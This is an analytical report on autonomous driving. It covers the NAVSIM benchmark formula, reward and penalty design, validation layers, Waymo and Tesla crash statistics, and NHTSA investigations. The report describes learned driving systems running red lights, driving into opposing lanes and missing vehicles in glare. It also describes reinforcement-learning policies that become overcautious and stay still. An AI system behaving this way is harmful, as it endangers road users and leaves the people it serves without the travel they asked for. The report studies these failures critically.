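A few planners now score higher than the recorded human on NAVSIM, which sounds like a direct refutation of the ceiling claim. The formula for the score shows what they achieved. In its first version, NAVSIM calculates

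$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC measures avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC staying on drivable ground, EP progress, TTC keeping a safe time to collision, and C comfort. The recorded human drivers average 100% on NC, DAC and TTC, 99.9% on C, and 87.5% on EP. Their total score is 94.8, and they lose almost all of the other 5.2 points on progress.

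A planner can therefore beat the human average only by getting further in the same time. *DriveZero*'s score of 95.3 requires an average progress score of at least 88.7%, even if every other score is perfect. Greater progress without a loss of safety is useful, but it isn't evidence of safer driving. The recorded humans already had perfect safety scores, partly because recordings of ordinary driving contain hardly any crashes.

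The formula also has no term for obeying traffic lights or driving on the correct side of the road. Drivers therefore lost no points for the violations Lian and colleagues found, which were driving on the wrong side in Singapore and turning against the lights in Las Vegas. A second version of NAVSIM adds terms for both, along with lane keeping and further measures of comfort.

Under that version, Lian and colleagues' PaIR-Drive improved on the humans' own paths but left most of their traffic-light violations in place. In the scenes where the humans had scored below 80, their average score for obeying traffic lights was 70.4 out of 100, and the refined paths raised it only to 77.5, leaving about three-quarters of the shortfall. PaIR-Drive searches for variations on a given path, and a small change to a path that runs a red light usually produces another path that runs it.

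A car on the road also has no human path to start from. When PaIR-Drive started from another network's plan, it scored 91.2 on the first version and 87.9 on the second, while the recorded humans scored 94.7 and 90.3. Taking the best of six candidate plans raised its scores to 94.0 and 89.6, still slightly below the humans. The result that beats the humans shows that their driving could be improved, but not that the system could make the same improvement without a human path to start from.

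NAVSIM scores a short planned path while the surrounding traffic moves as recorded, so it can't penalise a plan for startling other drivers. Many of its scenes are also easy. A network given only the car's own motion as input scored 65.6 in the comparison by Shang and colleagues.

### Wrong rewards, wrong traffic and too much caution

The size of each reward embodies a judgement about risk, whether or not the engineers intended it. Suppose a car receives 1 point for arriving, loses $C$ points for a crash, and gets nothing if it stays put. If the chance of a crash on the way is $x$, setting off is worthwhile when

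$$(1-x)-Cx>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x<\frac{1}{1+C}.$$

The crash penalty in the 2026 self-play study was $C=1$, which means the car should accept any crash risk below 50% if the alternative is not arriving. At the average rate given earlier, 3.3 police-reported crashes per vehicle per million miles, a five-mile trip has a crash risk of about 1 in 60,000. If $C$ is above 60,000, even a car as safe as the average human driver does better by not making the trip.

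*CaRL* (2025) notes that under a reward with no term for progress, the best policy in traffic that reacts to the car would be to stay still, because the other vehicles would go round it. In Waymo's 2022 experiment, adding a small reward for progress made the car travel considerably farther with little loss of safety, but a large one made it less safe.

Another approach is to cap the expected amount of dangerous driving and maximise progress within the cap. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested five such algorithms on scenes from Waymo's public data. The paper explains that these methods often produce overcautious policies, partly because bad experiences early in training discourage later exploration. The algorithm with the lowest penalty for collisions and leaving the road, 1.15 per scene, reached its destination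 in only 67% of scenes. It also left the road most often, so caution wasn't the only problem. The others reached their destinations in 81–89% of scenes, with penalties of 1.96 to 2.61.

Giving the policy a forecast of how soon it was likely to break a safety limit raised that algorithm's success rate to 92%, with a cost of 1.22. A car that can identify dangerous situations can drive less cautiously in the others. But in scenes from Boston, the same change raised the success rate from 52% to 71% and more than doubled the cost, so the forecast doesn't reliably remove the trade-off.

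Simulated traffic also distorts training. Replayed drivers can't react, so a car is penalized for going more slowly than the original driver did. When the other cars run copies of its own policy, they react too predictably, and it is rewarded for relying on their cooperation. Cornelisse and colleagues found that policies trained against replayed traffic caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with that traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when all the cars ran the same policy. A low collision rate in training traffic may therefore show only that the policy has adapted to that traffic.

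### Rules around a learned planner

Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and check each path before the car follows it. A rule that the car must reach zero speed before a stop line turns every rolling stop into a full stop, whatever the training data contained. Engineers don't have to choose $\beta$ or train a network to stop fully. This works best when the right behaviour is easy to define and measure. It is harder to write a rule for how long to wait behind a cyclist than for where to stop at a line.

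A rule that forbids some human driving behaviour resembles a quantilizer, because the car then chooses from only part of what people do. If the rule forbids 2% of that behaviour and the car chooses from the rest in the original proportions, any remaining kind of harm becomes at most $1/0.98$ times as common, an increase of about 2%. If it forbids 99%, a remaining kind of harm can become up to 100 times as common, because the car is left with manoeuvres that people seldom make. Narrow rules that exclude clear dangers therefore change the rest of the driving very little.

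Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), who lead Mobileye, argue in *Autonomous decisions* that a network shouldn't have to learn from examples what engineers can calculate. They accept that dividing a system into engineered parts can limit what it represents about the world, but argue that each part then needs far less data.

They support the argument with a calculation about correcting failures one by one. Suppose a system fails once in a million hours, the target is once in 10 million, and the failures come from 1,000 rare situations that are all equally likely. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day meet one failure a day. To reach the target, engineers must fix 900 of the situations, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate would take about three years. It would actually take longer, because each repair makes the next failure rarer:

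$$\sum_{k=101}^{1000}\frac{1000}{k}\approx 2{,}300\text{ days},$$

or more than six years. They acknowledge that nobody knows how real failures are distributed, so the example shows only that relying on repairs alone could be slow.

Rules don't guarantee good driving either. In the NAVSIM comparison by Shang and colleagues, a rule-based planner with exact information about its surroundings scored 89.1, slightly below their learned system, which used cameras and laser sensors. The rule-based planner lost points on collisions and time to collision.

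Waymo combines learned planning with a check on its output. In its ten lessons from 200 million driverless miles, published in August 2026, Waymo favours a few large models over many small, specialised ones. But it argues against using a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, because nobody can easily see how such a network reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", and that a car can't undo a mistake by trying again.

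A separate validation layer on Waymo's cars compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. If the path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". The limits are fixed, but the layer is itself an AI system that uses techniques from reinforcement learning, so it is more flexible than a list of hand-written rules and harder to inspect. According to an earlier account by Waymo, such checks are possible because its main model also produces an explicit description of objects and roads.

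The lessons also address wrong rewards. Waymo's Critic, the model that flags poor driving, reviews millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones for safety, legality, smoothness and comfort. Waymo writes that without a strong Critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". Yet according to the earlier account, the driving system, the simulator and the Critic all build on the same underlying model. If that model misjudges a situation, all three may make the same error. Waymo also relies on human experts and a separate safety review before it releases new software.

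Waymo's tenth lesson is that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* presents this as aimed at Tesla, which is attempting that. The lessons describe Waymo's design and the reasons for it, but include no experiment comparing the system with and without the validation layer, and no figures for how often the layer rejects a path.

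Those figures matter because a backstop can reject safe paths as well as accept dangerous ones. A planner that proposes ten paths a second produces 36,000 an hour. If the backstop wrongly rejects one safe path in a million, the car has a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving, and some of these could make it brake hard when the driver behind sees no reason for it.

The number of dangerous paths the layer misses depends on how independent it is of the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once every million miles, and the layer would miss 1% of these paths if its misses were unrelated to the planner's errors. A dangerous path would then get through once every 100 million miles. But if half the dangerous paths involved an object that neither system had detected, one would get through about every 2 million miles, however strict the layer's rules were.

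## How crash rates of deployed systems compare with human drivers

Crash records from public roads show how a whole self-driving system performs, whatever mix of imitation, rewards and rules went into it. Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Tesla's evidence is harder to interpret because humans supervise most of its system's driving, and its driverless fleet has driven far fewer miles than Waymo's.

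### What a fair comparison needs

Companies and human drivers have different rules for reporting crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until June 2025 this included almost any contact. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that hurt someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, which would make the true human rate of injury crashes about 1.5 times the recorded one.

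Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers must also use the same units. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the matching human figure, as Waymo points out, is the number of vehicles in crashes per mile. Using the national figure of 1.88 crashes per million miles, instead of 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles, would make a robotaxi that is as safe as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

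Comparisons of crash rates depend on road type and driver group, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets and some groups of drivers crash more than others. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* adjusts one manufacturer's published crash rates for road type and driver age, and argues that such rates mean little without consistent definitions of crashes and exposure. A human who can take over from the system, in the car or remotely, may also prevent some crashes and cause others.

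### The IIHS study of Waymo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, tried to meet these conditions in a study published in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened on private property, had a human driving or weren't really crashes, which left 736. They read the written account of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They decided that 159 would or might have been reported, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

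Over 49.96 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Both rates exclude motorways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a human driver.

| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, all crashes per million miles | Humans, all crashes | Waymo, injury crashes | Humans, injury crashes |
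|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Austin is the only place where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, by 3%. It had two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 on average over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate, so the result is almost no evidence of how well the cars drove there.

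Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller advantage in San Francisco, 35%, may instead reflect inconsistencies in what gets reported to the police. The injury figures support this. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if many minor crashes in San Francisco go unrecorded. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in San Francisco, 81% in Phoenix and 77% in Los Angeles, although it had only 14 such crashes in total.

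Waymo's miles and the human miles are also divided differently among the four areas. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles and only 10% of Waymo's. If human drivers had driven Waymo's miles in each area and crashed at the local human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result.

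The researchers' judgement about which incidents a person would report matters much more. Driverless Waymos were in 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting them all would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers thought a person would definitely report would give 0.5, or 88% below it. Waymo would only match human drivers if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 incidents they left out. That seems unlikely, because across all companies, the federal reports mention police involvement in only 16% of the incidents the researchers judged too minor.

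Teoh and colleagues could not match the roads exactly. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other places outside Waymo's service area. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much of the difference in crash rates comes from Waymo driving on slower streets. Nearly half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, which lowers the number of injuries but not crashes.

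Streetsblog USA objects that human driving is far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues accept that crashing less often than the average driver doesn't make a system "safe". In the hypothetical population used earlier, the average crash rate was 1.95 times that of attentive drivers, so a system with a crash rate 68% below average would still have a rate 38% below that of attentive drivers. The ratio among real drivers is unknown, and IIHS did not compare Waymo with an attentive reference driver.

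The study helps with the earlier puzzle about rear-end collisions. Other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymos hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, with two such crashes in 50 million miles.

No other operator has data good enough for a similar comparison. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes that met the researchers' standard, and Zoox had ten qualifying crashes of any kind. Neither company published the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

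### Waymo's figures for serious crashes

Waymo's own analysis covers more driving and more serious crashes. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes per million miles that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. That is a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had three where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

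Waymo builds the benchmark from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. For injuries of any severity, it also assumes that 32% of human crashes go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably makes that comparison slightly less favourable to Waymo. But Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports, which it can't always obtain. If it had missed five serious crashes, the reduction would still be 86%.

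The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS found 1.27. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo's benchmark covers drivers in the dense city, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban region.

Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all its cities, including minor and alleged injuries. That is 55% lower than IIHS's overall human rate of 1.49, even in a deliberately harsh comparison that doesn't correct for location or unreported crashes. The two figures cover different years and somewhat different places, but the choice of benchmark seems to affect the size of Waymo's advantage more than whether it exists.

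Airbag deployments are a useful measure because airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which an airbag fired in any vehicle were 82% less common for Waymo than in the human benchmark. Waymo also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re of claims over 25 million miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human-driven vehicles in general and 90% less frequent than for those from model years 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

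These results apply only to the places and conditions in which Waymo operates. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have little snow and that it can't adjust the benchmark for time of day.

### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla compares FSD (Supervised) mainly with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Using only Teslas removes some differences between vehicles. A *major collision* is one that fires an airbag or another single-use restraint. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the previous five seconds, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over just before impact. The figures below are for North America from January to October 2025.

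| Road type | FSD miles (millions) | FSD major collisions | FSD, per million miles | Manual driving, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 1,206 | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% (34–54%) |
| Arterial roads | 201 | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% (55–78%) |
| Urban collectors | 423 | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% (41–57%) |
| Local access roads | 82 | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% (21–55%) |

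A single total for all the roads in the table would overstate FSD's advantage, because FSD did 63% of its miles on highways, compared with 46% for manual driving, and highways have the fewest collisions per mile. With all roads combined, FSD's collision rate is 61% below that of manual driving. If the manual drivers had covered FSD's mix of roads, they would have had about 752 major collisions. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer.

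Other differences may remain within each type of road. Tesla says it can't control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, light, or the difficulty of the situation, such as how often the car has to merge in heavy traffic. People decide when to switch FSD on, and they may prefer to drive themselves when conditions are bad.

Suppose difficult conditions make a crash four times as likely, and that they account for 30% of manual miles but only 10% of FSD miles. If both drive equally well, manual driving has a relative crash rate of $0.7+0.3\times4=1.9$ and FSD has $0.9+0.1\times4=1.3$, so FSD appears 32% safer. The real bias could be smaller, or could favor manual driving if people use FSD more when they are tired. Tesla therefore describes its results as associations, not as estimates of the system's effect.

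Even a perfect comparison would measure the car and its supervisor together. On urban collectors, FSD had one major collision every 2.6 million miles. That rate could come from a policy that would cause one every 52,000 miles by itself, with supervisors preventing 98% of them, or from a policy that would cause one every 260,000 miles, with supervisors preventing 90%. The second policy is five times as safe as the first, but both would have the same collision rate under supervision.

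IIHS warns that supervising a driver-assistance system is monotonous and that many people trust these systems too much. Tesla, however, reports a third as many signs of driver fatigue per mile with FSD on highways as in manual driving, though fatigue may also affect when people choose to use FSD. Tesla's figures are reasonable evidence that many supervised miles are safer than ordinary manual ones, but they don't show how the system would perform without supervision.

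### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's driverless fleet avoids that problem but has a short record. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post based on federal reports, counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026. A safety monitor was in the car for 19 of them. The other 24 involved driverless cars, which had covered nearly 2 million miles, so the rate was about 12 crashes per million miles. With so few crashes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 18.

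These are reported incidents, so they aren't directly comparable to IIHS's figure of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. IIHS judged only 17% of the reports on driverless Waymos serious enough to count. If the same share applied to Tesla, its rate would be about 2 per million, half the human rate. If all 24 reports counted, its rate would be three times the human rate. The share is probably well above 17%, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in 2025 and companies no longer have to report many trivial contacts. Still, the post's count can't establish the claim in its title unless someone classifies Tesla's reports as IIHS did Waymo's.

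Motorhead also describes the record as getting worse, with nine driverless crashes from May to July and 15 in August and September, but the distance driven grew quickly too. Tesla announced 380,000 driverless miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and 1 million by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On these rough figures, the rate was about 20 crashes per million miles up to the end of July and about 10 afterwards. The numbers are too small to show a trend, but they don't suggest that the rate rose.

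Remote driving also makes the crash record harder to interpret. In five of the 43 crashes, a remote operator was driving the car. Three of the five have happened since Tesla began removing safety monitors in January 2026. According to the reports for four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. These crashes reflect both human driving over a video link and the system's need for help. Motorhead found no cases of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, whose remote staff advise the car instead of steering it.

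Tesla's own account is more favourable. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, describes a Tesla safety report covering 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) up to 18 October. The report lists no injuries and no airbag deployments, compared with about nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments expected for human drivers. If four airbag deployments were expected, the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. However, the claim of no injuries conflicts with Motorhead's count, which includes a driverless crash that sent someone to hospital.

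More recent totals don't yet settle how crash rates compare with those of human drivers. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in two months of service for Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the distance driven. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports that it was unclear whether that included supervised driving. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla each week in October.

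### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet needs years to produce useful evidence. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of having none in $N$ miles is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is found from

$$e^{-\lambda N}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

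A fleet therefore has to drive $3/(1.2\times10^{-8})$ = 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used a human rate of 1.09 and calculated 275 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

Each fatal crash raises the number of miles required. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one fatal crash and 6.3 after two, so a fleet with two needs 525 million miles to show a rate below 1.2. If a system's true rate is only 20% below 1.2, a fleet needs about 12 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement.

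Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and were adding over 4 million a week (Waymo, 2026). They passed 250 million in the second quarter and, at that pace, would reach about 360 million by early December. At least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. One died in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles. The other was a motorcyclist who ran into a Waymo from behind in Tempe that September. Waymo's cars don't appear to have caused either crash, but human fatality figures also include drivers who weren't at fault.

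The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for Waymo, because it counts deaths instead of vehicles involved in fatal crashes and includes motorways. In the areas IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have been involved in about six over its 271 million miles. It was involved in two, which puts the upper bound on its rate at 6.3 per 271 million miles, or 2.3 per 100 million, just above the human figure. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough to test for a difference in deaths. Its record on serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't prove it.

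Tesla's supervised system, FSD, has driven over 6.5 billion miles, a distance in which Americans driving at the latest national rate would have about 66 deaths. That is enough for a rough comparison, but public records don't show which system was on in each fatal crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) tries to identify these crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more, but the federal records are redacted and the count mixes FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. Tesla's driverless fleet is much too small for this comparison. Two million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above 150 per 100 million miles, more than 100 times the national average.

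Software updates also make a fleet's record harder to interpret. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week takes over a year to cover 250 million miles, and its software will have changed many times by then. The record is therefore strong evidence about the current version only if engineers have other ways of checking that updates haven't made the system worse.

### What the records reveal about imitation

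Waymo's record shows that a driving system built partly on recorded human driving can be much safer than the average driver in the same cities. This doesn't refute the claim that a system trained only to imitate average drivers can't be much safer than they are, because Waymo also trains with rewards and checks each planned path. Its cars carry laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, use detailed maps, stay within approved areas and can ask remote staff for advice. Any of these could account for part of the improvement.

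Comparing Tesla with Waymo also doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. Tesla relies on cameras, but like Waymo it now adds reinforcement learning to imitation. If Tesla's driverless cars turn out to crash more often than Waymo's, the cause could be the training, the sensors, the maps, the roads or the much shorter time Tesla has been running a driverless service.

Some of Waymo's advantage would probably appear under any method of training. Its cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes than human drivers in the IIHS study and very rarely ran into the vehicle ahead. These types of crash should decline most when the driver is never drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. A system trained to imitate human drivers might show a similar pattern if it had learned to ignore their lapses.

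A direct test would compare a policy trained only on demonstrations with one also trained on rewards, using identical cars and randomly assigned trips. If one policy had 1.28 crashes per million miles and the other had twice as many, driving about 18 million miles with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo's fleet drives 18 million miles in about nine weeks. If the difference were only 20%, each policy would need nearly 340 million miles. A company would also need good evidence from simulation and supervised driving before it could responsibly run the weaker policy without a human at the wheel.

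## How deployed systems fail

Crash rates show how often automated cars crash, but testing the ceiling claim also requires knowing why. A car that repeats a common human fault fails as the claim predicts, while one that misreads a traffic light most people would read correctly fails for some other reason. Regulators have documented many failures in detail, but companies seldom publish what went wrong in training, so outsiders have to infer the cause from how the cars behaved.

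Each likely cause of a failure leaves different evidence. A habit copied from human drivers should appear in situations where most of them do the same thing. Drift into unfamiliar states should start with a small error that grows. A failure caused by a rare scene should occur in conditions unlike ordinary driving, and a sensing failure should show up in the car's log of what it detected. Investigators can sometimes trace a fault in rules or operations to a particular software release or staff decision.

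| Failure | Best-supported cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's FSD running red lights | Misread signals, or a misleading cue learned in training | Weak |
| FSD entering opposing lanes | Unknown, possibly made worse by drift | Weak |
| FSD crashing in glare, fog or dust | Information the cameras missed | Fairly strong |
| FSD at rail crossings | Unknown, possibly a rare scene | Very weak |
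| Waymo cars passing stopped school buses | Rules or operations | Strong for one incident, moderate for the rest |
| Waymo cars entering floodwater and closed motorway lanes | Rare scenes | Moderate |
| Waymo cars stalling in a power cut | Operations | Moderate |
| Robotaxis obstructing emergency services | Rare scenes and operations | Moderate |

Copied human habits aren't the best explanation for any of these failures, but that may be partly because of how cases are reported. People complain when a car surprises them, and hardly anyone is surprised by a car that rolls through a stop sign or speeds along with traffic. Rolling stops and speeding are still the faults most likely to have been copied from human drivers, even though they account for few of the official files.

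Crash records don't always show which system was driving. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, that killed an 82-year-old. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but not whether it was FSD or the simpler Autopilot. The crash is also poor evidence that the system copied a habit from human drivers, because running a stop sign is different from rolling through one slowly.

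### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

NHTSA opened PE25012, its main inquiry into traffic violations by FSD, on 7 October 2025. The inquiry covers about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. About 25 reports concern red lights, 22 driving into opposing lanes or turning the wrong way, and 11 using the wrong lane at a junction, such as going straight from a turn-only lane. Some complaints describe more than one of these violations.

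In six of the crashes, a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of these crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely before setting off again. NHTSA, working with Maryland's police and transport authority, found that several incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, which suggested the problem was repeatable.

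A self-driving car that stops at a red light and then drives straight across is unlikely to be copying a human habit, because people hardly ever do this and recordings of their driving should contain very few examples. The system may have misread the signal, and some owners complained that the car's screen showed the wrong colour. It may also have learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as the cars alongside setting off, which would be causal confusion. That cue would fail repeatedly at a junction where the next lane gets a green arrow first. Lawful right turns on red could add to the problem, because they give the network examples of setting off while the light is red.

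In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. For each crash, it asked what signal the system had detected, whether the detection was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. The fault is in perception if the system logged a red light as green, and in planning if it logged the light as red but the car planned to go anyway.

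According to NHTSA, Tesla has acted to address the problem at the Joppa junction, but the agency doesn't describe the change or give figures for how well it worked. Correcting a map would fix only that junction, while retraining the network might also remove the same weakness elsewhere. Nationwide, reports rose from 58 to 80 between October and December, mostly because owners filed more complaints. News of the inquiry may have prompted some of these complaints, so the increase doesn't show that the cars were getting worse.

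NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to describe its tests and software changes. NHTSA has not announced a conclusion, and the inquiry is still at its preliminary stage.

The inquiry also covers whether drivers had time to intervene. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 15 metres per second. To stop gently, at 3 m/s², it must start braking 37.5 metres before the line. At 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, it can start braking as late as 14 metres before the line. A supervisor who expects a gentle stop therefore has about 23 metres, or 1.6 seconds, to notice that the car isn't braking and press the pedal hard. A surprised driver can easily need 1.5 seconds to react. A car that sets off from a standstill is easier to stop, but only if the supervisor is still watching the light.

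The wrong-way cases are harder to explain. Some cars entered the opposing lanes during or after a turn. Drift could help explain why a car stays there, because recordings of careful drivers almost never show them returning from the wrong side of the road, but it doesn't explain why the car entered those lanes. Other cars crossed a double yellow line while going straight. People sometimes do that to get around an obstacle, so a few of these cases might involve a copied habit, but the public descriptions aren't detailed enough to tell.

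### Rail crossings

NHTSA included rail crossings in the same inquiry. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reports that senators including Richard Blumenthal had called for an investigation in September 2025, citing a growing number of near-collisions. In its December request, NHTSA defines the suspected defect to include ignoring signals, signs or markings at crossings, and asks Tesla to identify every incident at a crossing. The agency has not published a separate count of these incidents, so nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can say how common the problem is.

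One plausible cause of failures at railway crossings is that drivers rarely have to stop there. Suppose the barriers are down or the lights are flashing on one approach in 50, and recorded drivers cross without stopping on the other 49. A policy that always drives across would match the humans 98% of the time, so an average over all approaches would hide a fatal error. But if Tesla's fleet supplied millions of approaches, the network would still have plenty of examples of stopping, so rarity would be a weaker explanation here than for failures on flooded roads. Misreading the signal would also make the system drive across.

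The error is also unusually dangerous because a train can't swerve or stop in time to avoid the car, as another driver often can.

### Glare, fog and dust

FSD relies on cameras alone, which can miss a vehicle in low sun, fog or dust. NHTSA began investigating crashes in such conditions in October 2024 and upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The inquiry now covers 3.2 million Teslas. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

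NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that injured someone. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect that the cameras' view had deteriorated or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The evidence that the sensors missed something is therefore much stronger than in the red-light cases.

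A late warning is of little use at high speed. At 29 metres per second (about 65 miles per hour), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² covers about 96 metres before stopping. That driver needs about 3.3 seconds of warning to avoid a stationary car.

Glare and fog trouble people too, but a person who can't see the road usually knows it and can slow down. A network trained on human driving may not learn to do this, because the camera and the driver don't always lose sight of the road at the same time. If a driver shades their eyes from low sun and carries on safely, the recording pairs a washed-out image with a steady speed. This is an example of the imitation gap. No published evidence shows that the gap contributed to the nine crashes, and poor perception alone could explain them.

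Tesla was slow to attempt its first remedy. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, and it began developing an update to its detection system the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

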